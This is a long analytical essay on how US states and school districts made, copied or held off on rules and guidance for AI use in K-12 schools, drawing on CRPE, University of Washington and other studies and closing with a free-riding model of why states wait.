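Tennessee's 2024 law, Public Chapter 550, requires local school boards and public charter schools to have AI policies, according to *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026). Ohio followed in 2025 with House Bill 96, which gave districts until July 2026 to adopt theirs. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, overlooked Tennessee's law when it wrote, after August 2025, that only Ohio had passed a law requiring all its districts to have AI policies.

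California was among the first states to issue guidance on AI in schools and to legislate on it. Senate Bill 1288, enacted in September 2024, required the state superintendent to convene a working group and produce guidance and a model policy, but it did not require districts to follow either.

### What a study of early adopters can show

CRPE has since studied 20 of the states it calls early adopters (Harrison and Dusseault, 2026, *States and AI*). Experts, including advocates and organizations that work with states on AI, recommended some of them. The researchers added others that had taken some action on AI in schools. They also tried to vary the states by geography and politics.

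From November 2025 to January 2026, the researchers collected public documents on the 20 states. They also surveyed education departments in 55 states and territories and received 29 replies from 28 of them. A separate survey of 100 partner organizations, such as nonprofits and universities, drew only nine usable replies. The researchers interviewed 14 state officials and nine leaders of partner organizations between December 2025 and April 2026.

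Of the 20 states, 18 offered training for educators, 17 worked with outside partners, 16 had issued guidance and 11 were piloting AI tools or strategies. All the guidance was nonbinding. In the wider survey, 27 of 29 respondents said their state had set out a vision for AI in schools or planned to, but only seven of 28 states and territories had imposed mandates on districts or planned to. Harrison and colleagues conclude that states find it easier to signal a direction than to help with practical matters such as buying or evaluating tools.

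They also sorted 39 states and territories into four types, from "Signalers", which have only begun to respond, to "Integrators", which are running pilots and measuring results. The published shares are 22% Signalers, 19% Explorers, 56% Condition Builders and 11% Integrators, which add up to 108%. The simplest explanation is that someone mistakenly divided counts of 8, 7, 20 and 4, which total 39, by 36, though the types can also overlap. If the divisor was wrong, about 10% of the group are Integrators and about half are Condition Builders, which are still preparing.

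The database is useful as a description, but it cannot show why some states move early, because the researchers picked the states for having moved. For example, 17 of the 20 states (85%) had partners. If 26 of the other 30 states (87%) also had partners, partnerships would not help explain why states moved early. If only five did (17%), partnerships would look important. The database doesn't cover those 30 states, so it is consistent with both possibilities.

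The way the researchers chose states makes the problem worse. Organizations that work with states helped to nominate the early adopters, and they presumably knew their own partner states best, which alone would raise the share of early adopters with partners. The researchers also gathered their evidence two or three years after the first guidance. A state with an AI specialist in 2026 may have hired one because it acted in 2024, and nonprofits may approach states that have already shown an interest.

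The respondents' own explanations don't settle it either. All 38 people who answered the question, state officials and partners alike, rated strong leadership in the education department as very or extremely significant in helping to bring AI into schools. An answer everyone shares can't distinguish early states from late ones, and many of the respondents were themselves the leaders. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose to take part and were already working on AI, so the findings may overstate how active states are.

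"Early" is also a loose label. Ballotpedia counted 27 states that had published guidance by August 2025. If CRPE counted guidance the same way, at least 11 of those states were outside its sample, while four of its early adopters had no guidance. One official interviewed for the study described "a deliberate wait" before issuing any.

To find out what causes some states to act early, a researcher would need data on every state, including those that did nothing, with their traits measured before ChatGPT appeared. CRPE's 2023 letter to all 51 departments was closer to this design, but only two departments had published guidance by then, which is too few to compare. With 27 adopters, a year-by-year model like Berry and Berry's becomes practical.

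### Testing the possible drivers

Until someone does that work, the cases can at least rule out some simple explanations if they include governments that could have acted early but didn't.

Size probably has more to do with which early movers became famous than with who moved early. The country's two largest districts, New York and Los Angeles, both blocked ChatGPT within five weeks of its release. But of the nine large districts whose positions Chalkbeat established in January 2023, only one other, Baltimore County, had blocked it. Chicago, Philadelphia, Prince George's County in Maryland, Jefferson County in Kentucky, Orange County in Florida and Northside in Texas had not. The early states included California, the most populous, but West Virginia also published guidance before Texas, New York or Florida.

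Staff capacity explains little about the blocks, which needed hardly any staff. It matters more for guidance, because somebody has to know enough to write it. In Oregon, California and North Carolina, the people who wrote or presented the guidance already worked on digital learning, computer science or information systems. However, Harrison and colleagues found that education departments typically give AI work to exactly these teams, so having such a team can't explain why these states moved first. A department can also get expertise from outside. West Virginia used TeachAI's toolkit, and in Arizona a university institute coordinated and published the guidance. Some expertise seems necessary, whether in-house or from outside, but many states seem to have had enough of it and waited anyway.

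Media attention could help explain why districts blocked ChatGPT so quickly. The chatbot was five weeks old when the Associated Press covered New York's decision, and districts probably would not have reacted so fast to a product nobody was writing about. But national coverage reached every district at once, so it cannot explain why Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT and Chicago did not. Differences in local pressure might. Jefferson County, which left ChatGPT open, told Chalkbeat that no one had raised any concerns about it. That is only one district's account, though, and no one seems to have counted complaints elsewhere.

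The best evidence that leadership mattered is that similar districts chose different directions. Fresno and Los Angeles are both large California districts under the same state law, but they responded differently. *School districts prepare for AI* (Nittle) reports that Fresno's superintendent, Bob Nelson, was not much troubled by the chatbot and wanted students to learn to use it "safely and responsibly". Wichita, Kansas, with 50,000 students, also embraced ChatGPT soon after its release, and *ChatGPT Is Everywhere in This District. Here's What It Looks Like* (Meisner, 2023) begins with the district's chief information officer, Rob Dickson. The Kansas education department, by contrast, told CRPE in 2023 that it had not even discussed issuing guidance. But leadership is too easy to find as an explanation afterward, because every district, early or late, has an official who made the decision.

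A district's prior work with AI may be a better predictor, because a researcher can check it in advance. The Peninsula district in Washington state was bringing AI into its lessons before ChatGPT appeared, and Ta and West report that its staff were ready to visit classrooms and explain how language models work. Seattle's district, also in Washington, blocked ChatGPT.

The best explanation for the early blocks is that they took little effort and were easy to undo. Districts already had filters running, and various large ones added ChatGPT to blocked lists that included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Baltimore County didn't regard its block as a policy. New York let schools ask for exceptions and lifted its block within about four months. In 2026, both New York and Los Angeles imposed moratoriums. For an official who knew nothing about the tool, blocking it for a few weeks while finding out more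 was a reasonable choice, although the delay hurt students who had no other access.

Chicago could have blocked ChatGPT just as easily, but it did not. Leaving a site open is as easy to reverse as blocking it, so the ease of blocking can explain why a district worried about cheating blocked ChatGPT at once instead of waiting for a study, but not why one district was more worried than another.

How easy each action was does better at explaining the order in which the different kinds of action arrived. Blocks took weeks and guidance took about nine months. Guidance takes more work than changing a filter setting but is still easy to revise. North Carolina, for example, has updated its guidebook 20 times in two years. The first mandate for districts took more than a year. A mandate needs a bill and a majority to pass, and another bill to repeal. Legislatures are also slower and meet on fixed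 calendars, so difficulty is not the only reason mandates came last. A state that wants to control frontier AI developers has no filter to adjust and usually has to pass a statute, so Tennessee's law is a closer parallel than Los Angeles's block.

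## Copying: where states took their school guidance from

When Oregon's education department wrote its guidance in the summer of 2023, no other state had published any. Officials who started later could read other states' documents and, from October 2023, use a template. By the end of August 2026, the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico had published guidance, which is enough text to check who copied from whom.

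*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. The University of Washington team collected the latest version of all 36 documents, 1,539 pages in total, and recorded what each covers, which sources it draws on and who wrote it.

### What nearly every state covers

Two members of the team read every document and answered the same 30 questions about it, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the guidance deals with plagiarism. They worked separately, agreed on 86% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. They then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, answer the same questions. Its answers differed from theirs on 145 of the 1,080, and when they looked again they decided the model was right on 60. In Delaware's guidance, for example, both readers had missed a passage on using AI to impersonate people. The check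 probably improved the results, but it also suggests that the two readers had got about one answer in eighteen wrong.

| Topic | Share of the 36 documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 97% |
| Academic integrity | 97% |
| Bias in AI systems | 97% |
| Training for educators | 92% |
| Equal access to AI | 86% |
| Preparing students for work | 86% |
| Deepfakes | 50% |
| Budgets | 47% |
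| Rural or underserved districts | 42% |
| AI companions | 22% |
| Tribal or Indigenous communities | 14% |

A share of 97% means 35 of the 36 documents. The exception on all three topics is New Jersey's, which is three pages long.

States could have reached much of this agreement without copying anyone. Federal privacy law already bound schools in every state, and schools had rules on plagiarism long before ChatGPT, so any official drafting guidance would have started with both. Agreement is much weaker on problems that no existing rule covers. AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, appear in six of the nine documents dated 2026 and in only two of the other 27. The low overall share therefore partly reflects the documents' age, and states may come to agree on companions too once they revise their guidance.

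The yes-or-no method also makes the documents look more alike than they are. Hawaii's two-page guidance and Illinois's 408-page guidance both count as covering privacy.

### Whom the states cite

The team also searched the documents for every organization, law and state that officials had named or linked to, and found 328 distinct sources, with a median of 19 per state. The most common is FERPA, the federal law on student records, which 29 of the 36 cite. The U.S. Department of Education and TeachAI, the nonprofit project whose toolkit West Virginia used, follow with 28 each. COPPA, a federal law on children's online privacy, has 27, and ISTE, an association for educators who use technology, has 20. Most of the sources, 219 of the 328, appear in only one state's guidance.

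Memon and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare two states' lists. The index is the number of sources both states cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Suppose one state cites five sources, another cites eight, and three of the sources are on both lists. Together they cite 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 different sources, so the index is 3/10, or 0.3. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

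The mean overlap score for all 630 pairs of states is 0.13. Two states that each cite 19 sources would get that score by sharing four or five. The five most common sources account for much of the overlap. The 29 states that cite FERPA form 406 of the 630 pairs, and counting pairs this way for all five sources gives an average of 2.7 shared sources per pair. Outside federal law and a few national organizations, states mostly cite different sources.

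The index can miss some copying, because it falls when two lists differ in length. If a state took all ten of its sources from another state's list of 40, the pair would score only 0.25. Memon and colleagues give no comparison figure from another policy area, so it is hard to tell whether 0.13 is unusually low.

The team grouped the states into the Census Bureau's four regions and found that guidance was no more similar within a region than across regions. Pairs of states within a region scored 0.005 lower on average than pairs from different regions. When the team shuffled the region labels at random 2,000 times, pairs within a region came out at least as similar as in the real data in about three-quarters of the shuffles. But the regions are so large that the test could easily miss copying between two adjoining states. The South, for example, runs from Delaware to Texas.

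The Education Commission of the States reports that the Southern Regional Education Board, an association of southern states, published nine recommendations on AI in schools in early 2025. These could lead states in the region to adopt similar guidance, but they came too late to influence the current guidance of Alabama and Louisiana, which dates from 2024.

### A few early states and one template

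Twenty-one of the 36 cite at least one other state, with 61 citations in all. Of these citations, 36 are footnotes or reference-list entries and 17 are items in resource lists, which only point the reader elsewhere. In the other eight, officials acknowledged borrowing something specific. North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's "Human-AI-Human" model, in which a person starts and finishes any task that involves AI. North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for implementing guidance, and Wisconsin describes some material as "borrowed from" Washington.

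Oregon, Washington and North Carolina are among the most cited states. They published early, which gave later states more time to find their guidance, but publishing early was not enough. California was the second state to publish and has the most people, yet only four states cite it. If officials had simply followed the most prominent state, California should have been cited more. Washington may be cited often because it offered named models that another department could copy and use.

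Memon helped write Washington's guidance, as the study discloses, and one member of the team classified all the citations between states. This probably matters little for the total of 61, because anyone with the documents can recount the citations. Deciding whether a citation is a reference or an adoption takes more judgment, and the coder reclassified two citations on a second reading.

TeachAI, a project staffed and run by the nonprofit Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools, had more influence than any state. It released its AI guidance toolkit on October 17, 2023, according to its *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit* (2023). Oregon and California had already published guidance by then, and West Virginia published its own three months later. TeachAI's *A Collaborative Initiative Shaping the Future of AI in Education* (2024) lists Microsoft and the Gates Foundation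 among the project's donors and counts 44 state education agencies as participants.

This influence is more concentrated than citation counts suggest. Sixteen states cite Code.org and sixteen cite Digital Promise, another education nonprofit, and both organizations helped write TeachAI's toolkit. A state that cites all three has mostly consulted one group of colleagues rather than three independent sources.

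However, Memon and colleagues counted a state as citing TeachAI if its guidance mentioned the project even once, so the figure of 28 shows how many drafting teams knew of it. They name only three states that reused its text. West Virginia and Utah adapted it, and Wyoming, they say, used it word for word.

Wyoming better fits the abstract's phrase "near-verbatim". The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for Wyoming School Districts on Developing Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2024) credits TeachAI and lists TeachAI's seven principles in the same order: purpose, compliance, knowledge, balance, integrity, agency and evaluation. Several of its discussion questions for districts are identical to TeachAI's, including one on the divide between students who have AI at home and those who depend on school for it. But Wyoming's officials also added the names of federal laws to the principle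 on compliance and wrote new questions about training parents and citing AI.

According to the toolkit's instructions, its examples are "not meant to be copied verbatim", although its license lets anyone share and adapt them for noncommercial purposes. Copying didn't replace consultation. The Wyoming Department of Education took advice from seven groups, including librarians, principals and school board members, according to its *WDE releases guidance for developing artificial intelligence use policy* (2024).

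States that borrow text can also adopt the position it takes. TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) calls enforcing broad bans "a futile effort" that widens the gap between students with and without their own devices. Wyoming also adapted a table from Washington, which tells readers that they cannot plausibly avoid generative AI or turn it off. A department that starts from such texts is already leaning against a ban before its committee meets. This could help explain why state guidance so consistently steered away from bans in early 2024, though most experts held the same view.

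Some copying is visible without special tools. *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026) praises Utah's advice on cheating and, separately, Delaware's. Both passages recommend that teachers ask students for "personal context, original arguments, or original data collection", in exactly those words. The two states almost certainly had a common source. The most likely one is TeachAI's template, which Memon and colleagues found that Utah had adapted.

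The team also used a computer to look for shared wording across the documents and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. Because the phrases overlap, a copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so about 70 such passages would produce the whole total. Two states that quote the same definition from a federal law would also count as a match.

### Demographics, money and party

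If each state had written guidance for its own schools, the priorities in that guidance should reflect the state's conditions. Memon and colleagues ran 16 tests of this. Each test ranks the states on a characteristic, such as the share of residents who live in rural areas, and checks whether states whose guidance covers a related topic rank higher or lower than expected by chance.

Only one of the 16 tests gave a clear result. States whose guidance discusses tribal or Indigenous communities have a larger share of Native students, with a median of 10.3% against 0.4% for other states. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, and it remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

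The other demographic tests found no reliable predictors of what a state's guidance covers. States that mention rural or underserved districts are, if anything, less rural than states that do not. A state's share of English learners or students with disabilities made no detectable difference to whether its guidance discusses them. States with better broadband or fewer poor students were no more likely to cover equal access, and spending per pupil did not predict whether a state covered training, budgets or job skills. The share of Democrats in the legislature did not reliably predict whether the guidance covered any of seven topics related to equity and responsible use.

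These results are consistent with states drawing on the same national sources whatever their circumstances, but 36 documents are too few to rule out moderate differences. If 18 documents covered a topic and 18 did not, a test of this kind would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were, by a rough calculation, close to a full standard deviation. With a difference that large, a state picked at random from one group would outrank a state picked from the other about three times in four. The test would miss a difference half as large more than two-thirds of the time.

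Most of the splits were less even than that. Only three documents, from Indiana, New Jersey and Utah, lack advice on training educators. The median state with such advice spends about $3,600 more per pupil than the median of those three, but three states are too few for the test to find that difference significant. The test also found no significant difference by party, although legislatures are 62.5% Democratic in the median state that discusses rural or underserved districts and 38.1% in the median state that does not. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual cutoff of 5%, so calling this "no relationship" is too strong. Where 35 of 36 documents cover a topic, state characteristics can't explain the variation because there is hardly any.

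The team already had all the state guidance it could find, so collecting more documents won't solve this soon. Researchers could learn more by grading how much each state says on a topic and what position it takes. They could also compare the 36 states that published guidance with those that didn't, since politics or budgets may influence that choice.

### Learning or emulation

States were arguably learning from each other. Officials clearly read each other's guidance and adopted workable parts of it, such as a scale showing how much AI a student may use on an assignment. Many have since revised their documents. Learning from departments that had already written guidance was sensible, and it probably saved some others from bad mistakes.

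There is very little sign, though, that states learned from evidence that a policy works. When the team classified the citations between states, it looked for cases where one state compared itself with another or recommended following another's example, and found none. Wyoming's references are mostly the TeachAI toolkit, sessions at an education technology conference, and practical books for teachers. They also include a journal article that lists ethical principles but doesn't test any policy.

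Boser and Hensley of The Learning Agency, an education consultancy, found the same gap in the advice on buying AI products. Georgia's guidance, for instance, links to a catalog of approved apps, but the catalog's reviewers checked security and privacy, not whether students learn more. Boser and Hensley also judged that no state's guidance had emerged as a clear model for others.

At least one state may have cited good evidence. Memon and colleagues traced 14% of the links between states and their sources to research institutes, think tanks and universities. But they sorted sources by publisher, so their figures don't show how many of these works report results. Even a sound study of an AI tutor would only show that a tool can help students. It wouldn't show whether a state's guidance changed anything in classrooms, and none of these studies found a state that cites evidence on this. For the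 states that published in early 2024, no such evidence could have existed.

Emulation of a shared template fits the evidence better. States relied on the same few respected organizations, largely regardless of local conditions and without evidence of results, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of organizations would predict. Few states followed California, which is hard to explain under any theory in which states copy the most prominent government. It is easier to explain if the respected body was TeachAI, with Oregon and Washington as early examples.

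Convenience may also explain much of the copying. Memon and colleagues describe what states did as "soft" outsourcing, in which a department lets nonprofits develop ideas for it without a contract. CRPE reports that partnerships sometimes substitute for the capacity of state education agencies. An official who copies a template to save three months of work may not particularly admire the people who wrote it. To separate admiration from convenience, a researcher would need to know how many people each department had available in 2023. If convenience was the motive, the smallest teams should have copied most. The study measures spending per pupil, which mostly reflects what districts spend on schools and is a poor guide to department staffing.

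Coercion explains when some guidance appeared. Illinois law set a deadline of July 1, 2026, and the Illinois State Board of Education's 408-page *Statewide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went to the governor and legislators on June 30. The statute did not supply the document's content. Federal privacy law did supply some of the content of guidance everywhere, so the most widely shared topics are poor evidence that states influenced one another.

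States and TeachAI influence each other. TeachAI's *Guidance for AI in Education* reviewed the guidance that states had issued through January 2025, and the toolkit's next edition, in May 2025, recommends examples from Oregon, North Carolina and Georgia. A department drafting guidance today might find that the toolkit and five states agree, but much of that agreement would be the same few judgments counted several times, as in an informational cascade.

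Memon and colleagues summarize two other 2026 studies that reach similar conclusions using different methods, one by Qurrat ul Ain Rasheed and one by Jacqueline McCune and colleagues. Both read state guidance documents and found that states treat AI mainly as a risk to manage, and less as a tool to bring into classrooms. Rasheed also found that states consistently cover ethics and privacy, and attributed their common vocabulary to policy diffusion.

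Rasheed finds that equity gets little attention, yet 86% of documents mention equal access. Both can be true if most states mention equal access only briefly, and the low figures for rural and tribal communities suggest that they do. The emphasis on risk is harder to reconcile with Memon and colleagues' account of states urging schools to prepare students for an "AI-driven" future. The team did not score attitudes, so its quotations show that some states write this way but not how common this is.

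Adams and colleagues differ most from the rest. They used laws, executive orders and task force reports as well as guidance, and concluded that political support, institutional capacity and policy priorities shaped how each of their four states responded. Memon and colleagues found almost no sign that politics or capacity mattered. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because three of Adams's four states (Texas, Florida and New York) are absent from the 36 documents Memon's team studied. Perhaps politics and capacity influence whether a state acts and whether it passes a law, while officials who do write guidance borrow from the same sources. Four states are too few to establish this, but it would reconcile the two studies. Rasheed, Adams and Memon's team all agree that states drew on common reference points rather than each working out a policy alone.

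### Similar wording, different practice

Two states can use the same words in their guidance and still run their schools quite differently, including in ways that matter to a student accused of cheating. Academic integrity is a topic in 97% of the documents, but Ballotpedia found that Mississippi allows cautious use of AI-detection software, while Hawaii and Washington warn against it.

Guidance text also loses influence before it reaches the classroom. Wyoming's districts must still write their own policies, according to Government Technology's *Wyoming Education Department Issues Guidance on AI*. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Department Of Education Says Prepare For AI* (2026) reports that some members of the legislature's education committee warned against AI in schools in June 2026, two years after the department's guidance came out. "The job of a school is to create real intelligence,"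 said Representative Ocean Andrew, though the committee drafted no bill.

The best evidence on local practice comes from Britten (2026), *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, which covers the published policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states. About 63% of these districts and schools were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% (19) referred to state guidance. So at least three-quarters of the 77 or so in states with guidance either ignored it or used it without saying so.

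Wisconsin's guidance openly borrows from Washington's. Yet the Wisconsin districts and schools in Britten's sample average 3.6, toward the restrictive end of her scale, while she credits early adopters in Washington with helping to make the West one of the regions most welcoming to AI. The averages rest on only a few policies per state, and the sample is not random, so the size of the gap means little. Maryland is a more certain case. Its 2026 guidance describes how AI should support students' thinking in school, yet Frederick County bans students from using AI.

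Guidance with similar wording can also differ in legal force. Tennessee has a mandate, but it is missing from the 36 documents because its education department has issued no guidance of the kind the team collected. Britten found that districts follow a state more reliably when the law requires it. Comparing only the texts would therefore leave out one of the states with the most power over its districts. For frontier AI laws that share language, comparing only the texts could likewise miss differences in legal force.

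School policies can also converge even when their wording differs. The most common policy in Britten's sample, at 44%, lets students use AI only when their teacher allows it. Districts across the country adopted this rule, most without citing their state.

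## Inaction: why many states and districts set no rule

A state may have published nothing about chatbots in schools because it hasn't noticed the issue, has nobody free to write guidance, thinks districts should decide, or wants to see how other states do first. These states look the same on a map of state rules, but different things would lead them to set a rule. Hiring someone would help a state that is short of staff, but it wouldn't change the position of a state that believes in local control.

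### Four reasons for a blank

Not noticing is the hardest of the four to document, because officials don't discuss an issue they haven't noticed. In summer 2023, CRPE searched the websites of 59 state and territorial education departments (Dusseault and Lee, *Review Finds States Are Slow to Give Guidance*). Only Hawaii's department had mentioned AI in connection with policy, when it called for a working group. But 30 of the 59 had referred to AI on their sites since the previous August, so at least half knew about it. Low attention was probably more common than ignorance. A California middle-school principal told Education Week in early 2025 that the lack of a clear policy had caused no confusion, because only a couple of her teachers used AI often and the others had different priorities.

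Idaho seems to have lacked the capacity to write AI guidance. State officials said in May 2023 that they were starting to talk with districts about AI. When Harrison and colleagues studied the state more than two years later, its education department still had no formal guidance, though it was running AI workshops with a state science agency and other partners. Across the states they studied, few education departments had anyone whose main job was AI. One official relied on an AI consultant whose funding might not last. Poorer schools seem to have the same problem. In a RAND panel, teachers and principals in higher-poverty schools were about half as likely to have AI guidance as those in lower-poverty schools.

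Iowa left the choice to its districts. A spokesperson for its education department said in 2023 that decisions about academic honesty and blocking websites were local. Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming gave CRPE similar answers that fall. Wyoming and North Dakota have since published guidance, so local control does not always prevent a state from giving advice. In Montana, the school boards' association released boilerplate policy text in fall 2025, and districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to adopt in June 2026, according to GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026).

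Streator Township High School in Illinois deliberately put off writing a full AI policy while it waited for instructions. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal, told Langreo (2026), in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*, that the school would wait to hear from the state board, and perhaps the federal government, so that it would not have to "reinvent the wheel" later. Some state departments also delayed deliberately, to ask schools what they needed. Neither Streator nor these departments were waiting for evidence that a particular rule worked.

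No rule gets written when each level of government waits for another to act, and this can go on for some time. Streator was waiting for the state while some states were leaving the matter to districts. The education departments of Colorado and Montana told CRPE in 2023 that they would issue guidance only after the legislature or the state board directed them to. Each body had a defensible reason to do nothing, so nobody wrote a rule. In Illinois a statutory deadline ended the waiting, and the state board published its guidance a month after McGurk's interview appeared.

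Some districts have chosen not to write a separate AI rule. In Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*, Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association described how some district leaders think: "I don't have a calculator policy. Why would I have an AI policy?" These leaders believe that their general technology policy already covers chatbots, and they may be right. Surveys that ask only about AI policies will count their districts as having none.

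### From no guidance to 35 states

In May and June 2023, a consultancy surveyed 104 state education technology officials from 45 states, Guam and the Defense Department's schools. While 55% saw growing interest in AI guidance, only 2% said their state was working to provide it, according to Education Week's *Schools Want Guidance on AI Use in Classrooms* (2023). That fall, 21 of 51 education departments told CRPE they had no plans for guidance. Six departments referred CRPE to a federal report on AI and teaching published in May.

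States then issued guidance quickly. Ballotpedia counted 27 states with guidance in August 2025, and *States Take Next Steps on Governing AI Use in Schools*, from the National Association of State Boards of Education (NASBE), put the total at 34 by the end of that year. Memon's team found 35 by the end of August 2026, plus Puerto Rico. That leaves 15 states and the District of Columbia without guidance, so at least five of the 21 departments with no plans in 2023 must have issued guidance since.

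These counts are accurate to within a few states. Langreo reported 36 documents in May 2026, including Puerto Rico's, and noted that Illinois had none. Memon's team also counted 36 in August but included Illinois, so the two lists must differ elsewhere too. One difficulty is deciding whose guidance to count. A nonprofit led the work in Colorado and a university institute led it in Arizona, and both states' education departments endorse the results.

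Far fewer states have gone beyond advice. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), a tracker Education Week keeps updated, counted at least 11 states with a comprehensive policy on AI in schools as of November 16, 2026. In May, Education Week had counted at least seven with laws requiring districts to develop policies. These categories may not match exactly, so the size of the increase is uncertain. States now differ more in whether they impose requirements than in whether they have issued any guidance.

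Legislatures considered many more bills than they passed. In 2025 lawmakers in 21 states proposed 53 bills on AI in education and passed four, according to a Center for Democracy and Technology analysis summarized in *States Put ‘Unprecedented’ Attention on AI’s Role in Schools* (Langreo, 2026). Twelve of the 53 concerned setting up task forces, which postpone a decision on rules. By June 10, 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills in 27 states, of which 11 had become law. The share that passed rose from 8% to 15%, but the two organizations chose their bills differently. A third, the lobbying firm MultiState, counted more than 134 bills in 31 states in 2026.

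The 2025 count also shows how a tally of bills can mislead. The four bills that passed came from Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada. The count omits Ohio's mandate, the law that affected districts most directly that year, probably because legislators put it in the state budget. Of the laws passed in 2026, those in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia require districts to adopt AI policies.

### What reached districts and teachers

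Janice Mak of Arizona State University surveyed NASBE's members in late 2025 and described the replies in *Schools Are Largely on Their Own on Developing AI Policies* (Mississippi Free Press). She doesn't say how many people replied, so the survey is weak evidence of how common their views are. Respondents reported strong local influence whether or not their state had issued guidance. One wrote that some districts in their "local control" state had banned generative AI, and another wrote that their state had only a "basic requirement" that districts adopt a policy. NASBE also reports, from a survey of its members, that 32 states had frameworks for AI in schools but few had official policies.

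Britten found the same delegation in her sample of districts and schools, where the most common policy leaves the decision to individual teachers. A district can therefore have a policy and still not have decided much. The sample includes only districts and schools with published policies, so it can't show how many have none. Another 30 of the 122 restrict or prohibit AI. Britten thinks that prohibition is in many cases "a way of buying time", which would make some bans a form of deliberate waiting, though she allows that other districts restricted AI out of conviction.

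State guidance can also exist without reaching the people it is for. *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground* (2026), a research brief from George Mason University, draws on interviews with nine leaders in seven Virginia districts in summer 2025. Virginia already had a framework for AI in education, but one leader complained that the state "has encouraged without real guidance" on security, ethics and the law. Another said their district had blocked every AI tool it had not approved. Nine people from districts already working on AI can't represent all of Virginia, but their accounts show why a count of states with guidance overstates how much direction schools have.

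Teachers report even less guidance. A nationally representative survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026 about guidance on using AI in their own work. Langreo reports that 82% had no formal guidance, with 48% receiving only informal guidance and 34% receiving none. The question covered tasks such as grading and tutoring, so a teacher in a district with strict rules on student cheating could easily be among the 82%. This fits Britten's sample, in which 65% of the policies are mainly for students and only one organization has a policy mainly for staff.

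Teachers at a school with no rule may still not feel free to experiment. Ray Yanek, who teaches English at Streator, said some colleagues avoid trying AI because they don't know what is acceptable. Justin Wax, a principal in Louisiana, which published guidance in 2024, said clear rules let staff stop asking for permission. These are two people's impressions, but if they are typical, the lack of a rule discourages cautious teachers from using AI without restraining bold ones.

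### When waiting pays

Waiting can be the right choice. Suppose a rule is equally likely to help a state's schools, for a gain of 10 points, or to harm them, for a loss of 12. Adopting it now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average. If another state goes first and the result is clear after a year, the waiting state copies the rule only if it worked. The delay reduces the gain to 8, but the state loses nothing if the rule failed, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 8 = +4 on average.

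| | Another state tries the rule | No other state tries it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | −1 | −1 |
| Wait | +4 | 0 |

Waiting is better in both columns, so if all fifty states reason this way, they will all wait and nobody will find out whether the rule works. If one state had gone first, it would have lost a point on average while the other 49 gained four each, for a net gain of 195 points. Economists call this free-riding, because each state wants the results of an experiment but would rather another state ran it.

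Being able to repeal a rule makes going first more attractive, but states may still prefer to wait. Suppose a state can repeal a bad rule after a year, which cuts the loss from 12 to 4. Going first is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +3, which is better than no state acting but less than the 4 points from letting another state go first. If identical states decide at the same time, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when it sees a 75% chance that another state will act, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. With two states, each then acts with a probability of 75%, and the chance that neither does is about 6%. With fifty, each acts with a probability of only 2.8%, and the chance that none does is about 24%, so in this model having more states makes it more likely that none of them acts.

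Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that free-riding and politicians' wish to be reelected could leave a federal system with too little experimentation, contrary to the popular idea of states as laboratories. In Koleman Strumpf's 2002 model, decentralized government can produce either more or less innovation than central government. One reason is that places differ, and a state gains less by waiting for another state's result when that result is a poor guide to what would happen at home.

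The school record only partly fits the theory. Some states or districts did go first in blocking chatbots or issuing guidance. Those steps were easy to reverse, so they were probably worth taking even if nobody else acted. Most states did hold back on mandates.

The bigger problem is that hardly anybody measured the results. Waiting is worth +4 in the example only because the state learns whether the rule worked. If a state waits a year and then copies the rule regardless, it gets 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 9.6 = −0.8, assuming the delay also reduces the harm by a fifth. That is almost as bad as adopting at once. Many states that moved late were closer to this position, since their officials borrowed other states' wording without evidence of what it had achieved. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, told Stateline that few items in current AI documents for schools would go in the "we have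 evidence" column.

A state waiting for evidence would do something like what Louisiana did. Louisiana ran pilots of AI reading and math tools, required independent research on them, and expanded the promising ones after early positive results. Indiana surveyed teachers after a pilot of an AI tutor that reached 45,244 students in 112 schools. But these pilots tested products, so a state can't learn from them whether to let teachers decide how chatbots are used, or whether to keep chatbots away from young children.

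Delay can also reduce a rule's benefits. In the version with repeal, if a year's delay removed 4 points of benefit instead of 2, waiting would be worth only 3, the same as going first. Teachers and students did not wait for rules before using AI. The share of teachers using it at least a little rose from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025, according to Education Week's research center, and habits formed in that time may be hard for a later rule to change. For the many states with no frontier AI law, waiting is probably less harmful, because their residents benefit from other states' disclosure rules.

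### Ohio's duty to decide

Ohio responded to inaction by requiring schools to adopt an AI policy while leaving its content up to them. *Section 3301.24* of the Ohio Revised Code (2025) gave the state education department until December 31, 2025, to write a model policy. Every school district, charter school and specialized science and technology school then had until July 1, 2026, to adopt either its own policy or the state's. State senate education committee chair Andrew Brenner told the Dayton Daily News that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how they would use AI.

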